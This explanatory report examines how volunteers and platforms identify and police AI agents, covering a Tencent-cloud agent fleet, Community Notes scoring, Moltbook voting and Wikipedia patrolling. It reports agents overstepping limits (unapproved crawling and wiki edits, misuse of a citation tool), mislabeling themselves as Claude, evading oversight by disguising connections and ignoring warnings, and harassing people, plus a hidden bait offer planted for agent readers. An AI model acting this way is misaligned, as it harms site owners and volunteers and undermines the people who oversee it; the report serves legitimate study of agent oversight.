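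At a hackathon that began on 3 October, the volunteers counted how often people and programs submitted each site to the scanning service urlquery.net. Amap, a map service owned by Alibaba, was the most frequent on 4 October. The agents were trying to find out which entrance of a zoo, museum or park most Amap users navigate to. They sent some of their results to temporary online inboxes that outsiders could read.

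Perez, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese agent fleet*, published a preliminary report that same day. They call the agents a fleet because many ran in parallel with no sign of communicating. Their evidence on where the fleet came from had several parts:

- **Addresses.** Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong had created 14 of the 15 inboxes that the volunteers could read.
- **A server name.** Requests from the agents' own code had passed through an intermediary server called hysandbox-ats.
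- **Dates.** Late in the day by Universal Time, the agents labeled their work with the next day's date, as a computer set to China's time would.
- **Code.** The programs that the agents wrote resembled those of two Chinese models, Tencent's Hy4 and Zhipu's GLM.

The addresses show that the agents used Tencent's computers, but Tencent rents computers to customers, so the operator could be someone else. The time zone doesn't identify the operator either, because it covers well over a billion people. The server name is the best clue. *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (FintecDaily, 2026) reports that Tencent had obtained a security certificate in August for web addresses ending in hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com, and "HY" is the prefix of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of AI models. A customer unconnected to Tencent's AI work would be unlikely to run agents under that name, unless Tencent also lets customers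 use the same system. FintecDaily cautions that the evidence could not confirm that Tencent itself ran the agents.

The volunteers' later claim about who operated the agents was weaker than their first and easier to defend. The preliminary report describes the fleet as "likely from Tencent Hy". The full report of 14 October, by Eicher and colleagues, describes the agents as running on Tencent's cloud, in a setup "consistent with" Hunyuan's infrastructure.

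The volunteers also asked the agents directly. Their preliminary report included an offer, invisible to human readers, to help agents find data, and several agents accepted it. One wrote that it was running in a Tencent "hysandbox". It may have been repeating the report, which already named hysandbox-ats and Tencent and was presumably where the agent had found the offer. When the volunteers asked which model it was, it answered only that it was an automated research agent.

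Tencent responded on 16 October. It said that the agents were part of an evaluation of other companies' models and that the activity did not come from Hunyuan models (The Straits Times, *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, 2026). An anonymous source told FintecDaily that the evaluation team was separate from the Hunyuan team. If both accounts are right, the volunteers identified the right company but were wrong to suspect Hunyuan. The resemblance to Zhipu's GLM fits Tencent's account, since GLM is another company's model. But Tencent has an obvious interest in saying that the models were not its own, and outsiders cannot easily check that claim.

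### Agents that called themselves Claude

Perez and colleagues counted 211 scans from the fleet labeled "claude", the name of Anthropic's models, but concluded that the fleet was "almost certainly" not Claude, mainly because the code looked like the work of other models. TMTPost's *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了* reports that "claude" made up about 19% of the labels that agents attached to their scans.

The label is more likely a mistake, though FintecDaily treats it as a lie. A language model has no built-in record of which model it is, so it relies on what it learned in training and on its instructions, either of which can be misleading. Other companies' models sometimes call themselves Claude, perhaps because their training data included text that Claude had written. According to TMTPost, the researchers also considered that instructions from the software running the agents may have identified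 them as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

In a quick test for *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them. They named the right family but couldn't correctly identify their version or whether they were the large or small model in the range. The word "claude" is therefore some evidence that a model is Claude if there is already reason to think it might be, but much weaker evidence if the model is unknown. Variengien tested no Chinese models.

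Tencent's statement does not rule out Claude, since an evaluation of other companies' models could have included it. The case against Claude therefore rests on how similar the code looks, which is a matter of judgment. The volunteers are probably right, but "almost certainly" is a bit strong for the whole fleet if Tencent was testing several models at once.

### Identifiers, labels and logs

Outsiders would not have to infer any of this if agents carried reliable identification. Chan and colleagues assess two measures that would help them. An agent identifier shows that an agent is involved in an interaction and can also specify which one. An activity log records what the agent received and did, so an investigator can reconstruct events later. They also consider real-time monitoring, but whoever runs the agent would mostly have to do that.

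A disclosure label is the simplest identifier because it shows only that an account is automated. Some platforms required one long before current agents existed. Makhortykh and colleagues read the rules and technical documents of nine platforms in 2020 and 2021 and found that only Telegram, Wikipedia, Viber and Discord had explicit mechanisms for telling bots from people. Telegram and Wikipedia required the word "bot" in the account name. Twitter asked developers to disclose automation but had no clear mechanism for it. The study did not measure how many operators complied.

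Anyone can type a label, so it can easily be wrong. The "claude" labels on the Tencent fleet's scans were in effect voluntary identifiers, and a site owner who trusted them would have complained to Anthropic.

A digital signature is harder to fake. The operator, or the company that serves the agent, generates a pair of matching keys, publishes one, and keeps the other secret. The agent's software signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published key. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a valid one shows which organization sent the request, but not which model the agent runs on or whether the agent is behaving well.

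Companies began to use such signatures in 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released that July, signs its requests, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, checks such signatures. Adoption remained patchy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents, found that most had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026.

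Volunteers would gain little from signatures as websites use them now, because the website receives the signature with the request and a volunteer sees only the resulting page. For the public to benefit, a wiki would have to show the verified operator beside each edit, as it already shows the username.

Logs are more informative than identifiers but also more intrusive, since the log of an agent that handles someone's email will contain the email. Chan and colleagues point out that whoever runs an agent could in principle keep all its inputs but may choose not to, to protect users' privacy. They also discuss the risk that visibility measures concentrate power, since whoever holds the records of millions of agents knows a lot about the people using them. One compromise would work like a license plate. The public would see a code, the issuer would know which operator it belonged to, and an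 investigator with good reason could ask for the operator's name and the relevant part of the log. Volunteers could then report a misbehaving agent without learning who owned it, though they would have to trust the issuer to act on their reports. Keeping the owner's name private would also fit Wikipedia's rule against exposing users.

Dishonest operators will leave the identifier out, and honest ones may be tempted to do the same if websites block every agent that carries one. But if most well-behaved agents carry identifiers, an account that behaves like an agent and has none becomes more suspicious. This raises the proportion of guilty accounts among those that volunteers need to check, which was one of the most effective changes in the example above.

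Someone other than the operator could also identify the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that supply computing power could be important in overseeing agents that no large company deploys. A cloud company generally knows which customer was using an address at a given time, and Tencent could have answered the volunteers' question from its own records. But an operator can run a freely downloadable model on a home computer without involving a cloud company or the model's developer.

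*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove that they are human. A government or other trusted body would issue one credential to each person, who could show a website that they hold one without revealing who they are. A dishonest operator could not pass an agent off as a person by leaving out the credential, because an account without one would not count as human. But people could lend their credentials to their agents. Like Moltbook, the website would then know that a person is behind the account but not whether that person or an agent is writing.

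## Can votes, flags and crowd notes judge what an agent does?

On most social sites, a person who spots a misbehaving agent can't remove it. Depending on the site, they can flag the account to a moderator, vote its posts down, or write a note warning other readers.

| Tool | Who decides | What can happen to an agent's account |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | A moderator or the site's automated review | The site may delete a post or suspend the account |
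| Vote | Everyone who votes, through a ranking formula | Its posts become harder to find |
| Note | Everyone who rates the note, through a scoring formula | Readers see a correction under one of its posts |

An agent whose posts attract downvotes or crowd notes can keep posting. Only a flag can lead to its removal, and the people who flag don't make that decision.

### Flags and the Instagram bot police

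A flag is a report to whoever runs the site, usually with a reason chosen from a menu. Schäfer (2025), in *Call the (Bot-)Police*, studied three Instagram accounts whose owners had appointed themselves to police automation. The earliest was active in July and August 2017 and targeted people who tried to attract attention by using software to like and follow others. Its owner posted a graphic reading "Like this picture or follow us if you are a bot", added popular hashtags and the names of German cities, and threatened to list everyone who responded.

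Bots of that kind liked any post with a chosen hashtag or location, so they liked the bait posts, while people had a good reason not to. The owner then followed all of the roughly 300 profiles that had responded, which made a public list of them. When a construction company liked one of the posts, the owner published a screenshot of the like, and the company liked the screenshot too.

The trap was cleverer than it looks because most people avoid a post like that, which keeps false alarms down. But the owner apparently never checked whether a particular like came from a program, and some people may have liked the picture as a joke. An agent that reads a post before responding would probably also notice the threat. Bait can still work on such agents if it offers them something useful, as the Swarmchasers volunteers showed with their hidden offer of help to the agents on Tencent's cloud.

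The other two accounts, one German and one American, pursued porn bots, which are fake profiles that use sexual content to sell material or spread malicious links. Followers sent in suspicious profiles, and the bot police published the profiles and urged everyone to report them together. The American account had more than 280,000 followers. The German one belonged to a group that organized on Discord and wanted to rid Instagram of bots by 2020. The group stopped posting that year.

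Instagram notifies users when it blocks an account they have reported, and the German bot police presented these notices as successes. The notices show that Instagram blocked some flagged accounts, but not that the number of flags made any difference. The American account complained in a meme that Instagram took two and a half weeks to remove a single bot. One complaint doesn't establish how long removal usually takes, but an agent that published 300 posts and comments a day, as one Moltbook account did, would add more than 5,000 in that time.

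One critic created a profile to protest that Instagram had banned innocent accounts after the bot police flagged them. Schäfer does not establish how often this happened. But people do flag things simply because they dislike them. Facebook once removed two photos of a transgender and non-binary couple after users flagged them, then restored the photos when the couple objected.

Schäfer calls bot policing digital vigilantism because the bot police had no authority, training or code of conduct. That criticism is strongest for the public shaming, which nobody reviewed. The harm from flagging depends mostly on how carefully the platform checks reports, and outsiders can't see that.

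Instagram's menu also had no option for reporting automated liking or following, so users could report only profiles and content. Someone who recognizes an agent by its pattern of activity therefore has to report an individual post, even if every post looks harmless.

### From votes to notes

Sites such as Reddit rank posts by score, so enough downvotes push an agent's post out of sight without a moderator. However, voters influence one another, so twenty votes are weaker evidence than twenty independent opinions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized experiment in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely.

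A simple vote also favors whichever camp is larger. Twitter, now X, tried to solve this problem in Birdwatch, a pilot that began in January 2021 and grew into Community Notes. Contributors write short notes on posts that may be misleading, and others rate the notes. In an early version, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the bridging model that replaced this rule. According to X, a note now appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

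The model treats a rating of "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- iᵤ is the rater's leniency.
- iₙ is the note's helpfulness, meaning the approval that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.
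- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software estimates each person's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, so it assigns similar viewpoints to people who tend to rate the same notes the same way.

X shows a note only if its helpfulness term is high enough. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current threshold in X's main scorer as 0.40. The note's viewpoint term must also lie strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass several other checks.

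A small example shows how this differs from a vote. Suppose 16 raters have viewpoint +1 and 4 have viewpoint −1. The example leaves out the mean, leniency and regularization (a penalty that pulls fitted values toward zero). The predicted rating is iₙ + fₙ in the large camp and iₙ − fₙ in the small camp. The best fit makes each prediction equal to that camp's approval rate.

If all 16 raters in the large camp and none of the 4 in the small camp approve of a partisan note, then iₙ + fₙ = 1 and iₙ − fₙ = 0, so iₙ and fₙ are both 0.5. If 12 of the 16 and 3 of the 4 approve of a cross-camp note, then iₙ + fₙ and iₙ − fₙ are both 0.75, so iₙ = 0.75 and fₙ = 0.

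| Note | Large camp | Small camp | Raw approval | Helpfulness term | Viewpoint term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross-camp | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.75 | 0 |

The partisan note would win a vote, but the cross-camp note has the higher helpfulness term. In this simplified case, that term is the average of the two camps' approval rates, so the 4 raters in the small camp together count as much as the 16 in the large one. The partisan note's helpfulness term clears the 0.40 threshold, and only the limit on its viewpoint term keeps the note hidden.

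Regularization makes the test stricter. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero to each note. A note with k real ratings keeps a fraction k / (k + 8.97) of its helpfulness, or 69% for 20 ratings. If the viewpoint terms stay the same, the partisan note drops to 0.35, which is below the threshold, and the cross-camp note drops to 0.52.

The same penalty delays good notes that few people have rated. A note as well received as the cross-camp one needs at least 11 ratings to reach 0.40. X's own Community Notes team similarly puts the effective minimum at ten in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

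### How notes perform on claims

The best evidence for notes concerns their accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. They also cite two studies of misleading posts that received notes. One found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and the other found that the post's spread fell by 62%.

However, few notes get that far. Laprevotte reports that X shows about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Earlier research found that notes had appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had taken place. Meta's similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads publishes only 6% of proposed notes, though Meta's *Community Notes* page stresses that the community decides what to write and rate.

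Many of the hidden notes might be good but have too few raters. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every check in the main scorer except the helpfulness threshold. About a third would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. But of the notes in that third that were at least 180 days old, 44% received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

X has used a second scorer since late 2025 to publish some notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes going further and publishing a note once its ratings are stronger, on eight separate measures, than those of several notes X has already published. In a test on past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. For notes that X also published, the rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, which would help little against an agent that posts every few minutes.

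AI now writes many of the Community Notes on X. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both language models and people write notes but only people rate them, and X admitted the first AI writer on these terms in September 2025. By June 2026, a single AI writer built by X's team produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while its notes received only 22% of the ratings.

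*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes a field test in which 13% of the notes by an outside team's AI writer reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes. But raters judged a smaller share of the AI notes unhelpful, 1.1% compared with 4.1%. The comparison probably understates the quality of the AI notes, because they had to be submitted later and collected fewer ratings, which the scoring penalizes.

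AI writers have made notes plentiful, but people still have to rate them. If AI began to write notes about agents too, the same raters would have to divide their attention among more notes.

### From claims to conduct

People rating a crowd note can usually open the source it cites and compare it with the post. Judging an agent's conduct requires other facts, such as whether the operator approved the action and how often the agent has done it. The OpenAI agents on DseWiki mostly posted links and answers. They were misusing someone else's wiki even if every answer was correct, and fact-checking the answers would not have revealed that.

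Notes work better when the harm comes from what an agent says. For example, one agent published a blog post shaming a matplotlib maintainer, and a note could have given readers the maintainer's side. Note writers could also point out that an account is run by an agent, if they had good evidence.

Bridging may also fail on conduct because it protects a minority only if the model has placed that minority on the other side of its viewpoint axis. X's model has one axis, which *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains as a way to avoid overfitting, and that axis reflects whatever has divided raters most in the past. Suppose that division is political, and three-quarters of each camp dislikes AI agents. A note that unfairly accuses an agent could then win support from 12 of 16 raters in one camp and 3 of 4 in the other. The cross-camp note had the same numbers, so the model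 would count a shared prejudice as agreement across a divide.

A second axis might help if it captured attitudes to AI. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) extends the model to two axes to test whether one is enough to describe raters' disagreements. But the model can infer attitudes to agents only from ratings that depend on those attitudes, and a platform has few such ratings until notes about agents become common. Coordinated raters are another problem, and *Gaming Consensus* (2026) mentions that X tries to detect cliques of raters.

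X does already use crowd ratings to control one kind of agent, its AI note writers. Miller and colleagues describe a trial period in which a new writer submits at least 50 notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and an automated classifier must find no abuse in at least 98%. After that, a writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is

(helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes,

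leaving out notes with too few ratings to count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Of 65 accounts that began the trial, 32 went on to publish notes for people to rate.

This is a sensible way to judge conduct with a tool made for judging claims. Many small judgments about an agent's work add up to a record that determines how much it may do, so no rater has to decide whether the agent is trustworthy. A site could treat other agents the same way, for example by limiting how many edits an agent can make until people have approved enough of its earlier ones. But the method works only if an operator registers the agent and accepts the limits. It also can't detect misconduct that doesn't appear in the notes, such as misuse of the site's data.

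Ratings also give the accused no chance to explain. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out that human moderators discuss difficult cases and that members can formally appeal decisions. They are arguing against handing moderation to a language model, but a scoring formula also lacks discussion and appeals.

### When the voters are agents

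The accounts that post and vote on Moltbook are supposed to be agents, though people control or imitate some of them. If agents reliably punished one another's misconduct, human volunteers would have less to do.

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1,312,238 posts and about 6.7 million comments from Moltbook between 27 January and 9 March 2026. The posts received 3,156,630 upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so about 0.6% of votes were downvotes, compared with a typical 10% to 20% on Reddit. Comments received 1,084 downvotes in total, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes.

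The votes did little to discourage harmful content. The ten accounts with the most content classed by the researchers as toxic, manipulative or malicious received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. One account, with 99% of its output in these classes, received 165 of those downvotes, so voters did react to some harmful content. But that account still received 5,933 upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues report no evidence that agents enforced community norms.

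Their explanation is that nobody had told the agents to vote. Every 30 minutes, a typical Moltbook agent downloads a checklist from the site and follows it. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for upvoting, although another file recommended it. After the site added the step, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. The increase is weak evidence for this explanation because it is based on four days of data, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly over the same period.

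A limit imposed by the site had a much clearer effect. On 8 February Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4.

Two other papers give a more hopeful picture. Manik and Wang's *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) analyzed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents. It classed 18.4% of the posts as "action-inducing" and found that a larger share of replies to these posts urged caution than of replies to other posts. Their follow-up, *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society* (2026), uses the same archive, so it is not independent confirmation. It found that the odds of a corrective reply rose 13.6% for each standard deviation increase in a post's directive language. For example, if 5% of replies to an average post were corrective, about 5.6% would be for a post one standard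 deviation more directive.

These findings often have less to do with risk than they appear to. In their first paper, Manik and Wang identified instructions by words such as "do", "use" and "should", so advice to read a poem could count as action-inducing. They identified cautionary replies by words such as "unsafe" and "risky". In the follow-up, they also examined whether corrections affected behavior. In 32 threads where they could measure a change, directive language tended to decline after the first correction, but the corrected agents showed no clear change in what they posted next.

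*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens after someone challenges a comment, for instance by asking for a source. It compared five Moltbook communities, chosen from a snapshot of about 7.9 million posts and 10.7 million comments made between 28 January and 17 February, with five matched communities on Reddit. The challenged commenter returned in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. The commenter returned and substantively addressed the problem in 34.4% of cases on Reddit, but in only 4 of 1,005 apparent challenges (0.4%) on Moltbook.

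The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because each measured a different behavior. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted votes, Manik and Wang counted cautionary words in replies, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether anyone answered. An agent can warn another agent without downvoting it, particularly if its checklist includes commenting but not voting. The warned agent may never return to read the warning.

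The samples also differ. Manik and Wang's sample had fewer than one comment for every six posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues' had about five comments per post. Corrections can be more common on more directive posts and still be very rare overall.

The studies conflict on whether agents object to one another at all. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a model trained on human debates and social media conversations, which classed only 0.01% of the relations between messages as conflicts. Such a model might not count "be careful with that" as a conflict, whereas a keyword search could count it as a correction. But keywords are unreliable here. Zhang and colleagues had a language model check the challenges their keyword method had found, and it confirmed only 22% of those on Moltbook, compared with 66% on Reddit. Allowing for this narrows the gap between the two sites in how often challenges drew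 a reply, from about 33-fold to 11-fold. Manik and Wang used different keywords, but their counts of corrective replies deserve similar caution.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents can respond to criticism. They gave four language models the same challenges and varied whether the model could see the text, received a notification and had more than one turn. Seeing the criticism made the largest difference overall. GPT-5.4's replies contained words of repair, such as an apology or a clarification, 40.9% of the time when it saw the challenge and 7.8% when it didn't. An ordinary comment on the same topic had no such effect. Moltbook could therefore probably get more corrections by showing agents the criticism they receive. But the experiment measured only what the models wrote in reply, and an agent can apologize without changing what it does.

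## What does Wikipedia's patrolling show?

Any volunteer who finds a bad edit on Wikipedia can undo it without collecting votes or waiting for a moderator. Volunteers also routinely check new edits, so bad ones aren't found only by chance. They have done this for two decades, which makes English Wikipedia the best-studied case of strangers checking one another's work.

### The path of a bad edit

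When a new account tries to add a false claim to a Wikipedia article, the first check comes before the edit appears. An edit filter compares each attempted edit with conditions that volunteers wrote, and it can log the edit, warn the person or refuse to save the change. English Wikipedia added a filter for possible AI-generated text on 5 December 2025 and one for possible AI-sourced citations on 16 September 2026. Since 24 September 2026, it has also warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot.

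A filter catches only what somebody thought to describe, so the claim about the chemist would probably get through. The next check is ClueBot NG, an anti-vandalism bot from 2010. According to *VEWS* (2015), a paper on detecting vandals, the bot scores edits with a neural network and reverts the worst, restoring the earlier version of the page. Much vandalism is crude enough for the bot to catch. A magazine feature excerpted in Waubonsee Library's *This Machine Kills Trolls* mentions "keyboard-mashed gibberish" and profane opinions, which bots and volunteers remove within minutes or even seconds.

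A plausible sentence about a chemist is harder to score, so the edit may go into a queue for human patrollers. Some tools put the riskiest edits first. One, STiki, considers the time of the edit, its wording and how the user's earlier edits fared. *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) describes how patrollers using such tools can undo an edit in a single click and move on to the next.

The bot needs a stricter cutoff than the queue. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017), which concerns Wikipedia's sister database of facts, explains that a tool for human reviewers should catch most of the damage, even if it also raises false alarms. A bot that reverts edits by itself should act only on the clearest cases, because no one reviews its decisions first.

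Sorting the queue by risk saves a lot of work. At the time of that paper, people made about two edits a second on Wikidata, or 172,800 a day. If checking an edit takes ten seconds, checking them all would take 480 hours a day, while checking only the riskiest tenth would take 48.

If the patrollers also miss the claim, someone who knows the subject may still catch it. Registered editors can keep a watchlist, which shows them recent changes to pages they choose. A watcher who has read the chemist's biography can spot an error that vandalism scoring would miss, although an obscure article may have no active watchers.

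Whoever reverts the edit can leave a warning on the account's public talk page. If the account carries on, anyone can ask an administrator to block it. Wikipedia's blocking policy says blocks are meant to prevent damage, not to punish. Editors who think a block was a mistake can ask for a review, and a blocked user can usually still appeal on their own talk page.

### Why reversal has to be cheap

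Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of a page in a public history, so nobody has to reconstruct what the page used to contain. Reverting a bad edit takes one click, however long or carefully written the edit was. Researchers often count a revert only if it restores an earlier version exactly and nobody then undoes it. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019) uses that definition.

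Speed matters because a false claim does more harm the longer it stays up. If v people read the page each hour and the claim stays up for L hours, about v × L people see it. At 20 readers an hour, a claim reaches one reader if it is removed after three minutes and 1,440 if it is removed after three days.

The public history also exposes the patrollers' own mistakes. Anyone can see who removed what, and put it back.

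AI agents weaken one part of this arrangement. A person who wants to fool Wikipedia with a long, convincing article has to spend hours writing it, while an agent can write it in seconds. A patroller can still remove the article in seconds, but someone first has to decide that it is bad, which may mean looking up every reference. Editors who clean up AI-written articles complain about having to do this checking.

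### When ClueBot NG stopped working

ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used the outages as natural experiments to compare how quickly Wikipedia removed bad edits with and without the bot.

The time to revert an edit almost doubled while the bot was down. Editors and other tools reverted a smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually caught up. So losing the bot mostly made reverts slower. Nobody timed the outages to suit the study, and a coincidence is less likely to happen four times, so the bot's absence is a good explanation for the delay.

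The volunteers evidently had enough spare capacity to cover for one missing bot in 2011, but they might not have coped if the number of bad edits had doubled in the same weeks. Agents pose a problem closer to that second case, because an anti-vandalism bot like ClueBot NG can detect little wrong with a polite, well-formatted article. Patrollers probably already have to catch such edits without the bot's help.

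### The hoaxes that lasted

*Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) provides the most detailed evidence on detection lag. It covers 21,218 hoaxes, defined as whole articles about invented people, places or events that editors had flagged and then deleted after discussion. Volunteers review new articles separately from ordinary edits, and they had looked at 80% of all new articles within an hour of creation and 95% within a day. The researchers measured how long each hoax lasted after that first review.

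| Time since first review | Hoaxes flagged by then |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% |
| 1 day | 92% |
| 1 week | 94% |
| 1 month | 96% |
| 1 year | about 99% |

Wikipedia's patrollers catch nearly all hoaxes within the first hour. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. Roughly 200 articles, or 1% of hoaxes, lasted more than a year. One of them, about an invented "Bicholim conflict", held Wikipedia's "good article" status for five years before it was exposed in 2012.

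Ordinary readers did poorly at catching the hoaxes that patrollers missed. Hoaxes that lasted longer collected more views before someone caught them, and 24 hoaxes passed 10,000 views. If every reader had the same small chance of flagging a hoax, the average number of views before detection would be about the same however long the hoax lasted.

All of these figures make Wikipedia look somewhat better than it is, because they include only hoaxes that somebody found, and nobody knows how many remain. Kumar and colleagues ran a classifier over the site's whole history and found others, including the biography of a supposed popcorn entrepreneur that had stayed up for 6 years and 11 months.

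The same researchers tested how well people spot a hoax by reading it. They paired 320 hoaxes with real articles and showed each pair to ten paid online workers, who could not search the web. The workers identified the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier's accuracy was 86%, but it fell to 47% when the classifier could use only the articles' appearance, which the researchers had deliberately matched. Its advantage came from facts outside the text, such as the creator's editing history and whether other articles had already mentioned the subject.

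The workers tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoax was usually the longer article in the pair. Patrollers can look things up, so they should do better than the workers did, but a patroller who relies on length and tidy formatting will trust agents too much, because agents can easily produce both.

Mentions of a hoax's invented subject also tended to appear in other articles shortly before the hoax itself, added by anonymous users who may have been the hoaxers. A patroller who judges one edit at a time would see only a harmless extra sentence. Paid editors have exploited the same weakness on a larger scale. In 2015, volunteers blocked 381 accounts that had been writing promotional articles without disclosing who paid for them, and connecting the accounts took an investigation across them. One operator can now run hundreds of agents, so checks on groups of accounts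 will matter more.

### Bots that ask permission

Wikipedia has allowed bots since the first ones appeared in 2002. One of those early bots turned census data into short articles about most American towns. Operators must now get approval before running a bot. The operator describes the task, and volunteers who specialize in bots usually allow a short trial and inspect the edits before giving full permission. The bot needs its own account, with a user page that identifies the person responsible. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or strays from its approved task.

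These rules make clear who operates a bot before it makes its first edit. Anyone can find the operator of an approved Wikipedia bot by opening a page, whereas the volunteers who traced a fleet of agents to Tencent had to work out the operator from server names and time zones. Operators need only give a username, so the rule is consistent with Wikipedia's ban on exposing people's identities.

Even so, outsiders who only count how often bots undo one another's edits can mistake routine work for conflict. *Even Good Bots Fight* counted these reverts and interpreted them as conflict. Geiger and Halfaker (2018), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, sorted the reverts by type and found that most were routine maintenance. For example, one bot adds a notice when an administrator locks a page, and another removes the notice when the lock expires,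 often after exactly 7 or 30 days. Genuine disputes were usually over within a day. On English Wikipedia, only 0.41% of the reverts between bots fit no other category and had "revert" in the edit comment, which is a strong sign of conflict.

Approval suits programs with a narrow task. A few dozen trial edits are good evidence about a bot that fixes broken redirects, since its next thousand edits will be much the same, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that chooses its own tasks. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026), crediting 404 Media, reports that TomWikiAssist's operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting. A trial of that task would probably show little about the agent's later edits.

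### AI-written articles and the agents behind them

Rules on AI-written text came later than the rules on bots. Volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and remove poor AI-generated material, and wrote a public guide to its signs, such as invented citations and promotional language. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI helped write about 5% of 3,000 articles created in August 2024. Some of these articles were harmless, while others promoted businesses or political interests.

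In August 2025 English Wikipedia began to let editors nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion of about a week. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded the cleanup project, called this a "band-aid". In March 2026 the volunteers prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite articles. Gizmodo lists exemptions for suggested copyedits to an editor's own writing and help with translation. Kitson (2026) reported in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* that Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales defended the caution that June. Wales said newer models made up facts less often but that the problem was still "very, very bad".

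TomWikiAssist arrived just before the March ban, but the older bot rules were enough to stop it. According to the news site ForkLog, Lebleu blocked it as an unregistered bot after it disclosed that it was a bot. Editors only had to show that the account was automated and unapproved, not that its articles were wrong. The approval rule therefore works well against agents, provided that someone recognizes the agent or it discloses that it is one.

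On 19 March editors reported a second, less forthcoming agent. Its account, HermeneuticMind, was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles, disguising where it connected from and ignoring warnings. Administrators blocked it too. The Wikipedian considers neither agent sophisticated or hard to catch, and expects more trouble from agents that never announce themselves and avoid the known signs of AI writing. Some editors argued that the existing rule on "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that the rule was mainly about speed and volume, and that an agent can easily edit at a human pace.

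TomWikiAssist also used the appeals process in an unexpected way. After it was blocked, it wrote what amounted to a formal complaint on its talk page, accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and asked uninvolved editors to file it on its behalf. Administrators responded by revoking its access to the page. People who appeal eventually get tired, which limits how much volunteers have to read, but an agent can keep writing and adding to their work.

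Patrolling helped less with the agents that the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, disclosed on 5 October 2026. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits by agents it linked to OpenAI, including some "potentially malicious" ones that tried to misuse a citation tool. The edits were not on pages that general readers see, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) explains that most were tests in sandboxes, the practice areas where anyone may try out an edit. Patrollers have little reason to worry about strange edits there.

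The agents also made millions of automated requests for data, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May. Patrollers could not have seen these requests, because they don't appear in a page's history and only the foundation had the server logs. The foundation started looking after hearing about agents on other sites. It found no evidence that the agents had stolen information or used its sites to coordinate.

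### The cost to newcomers

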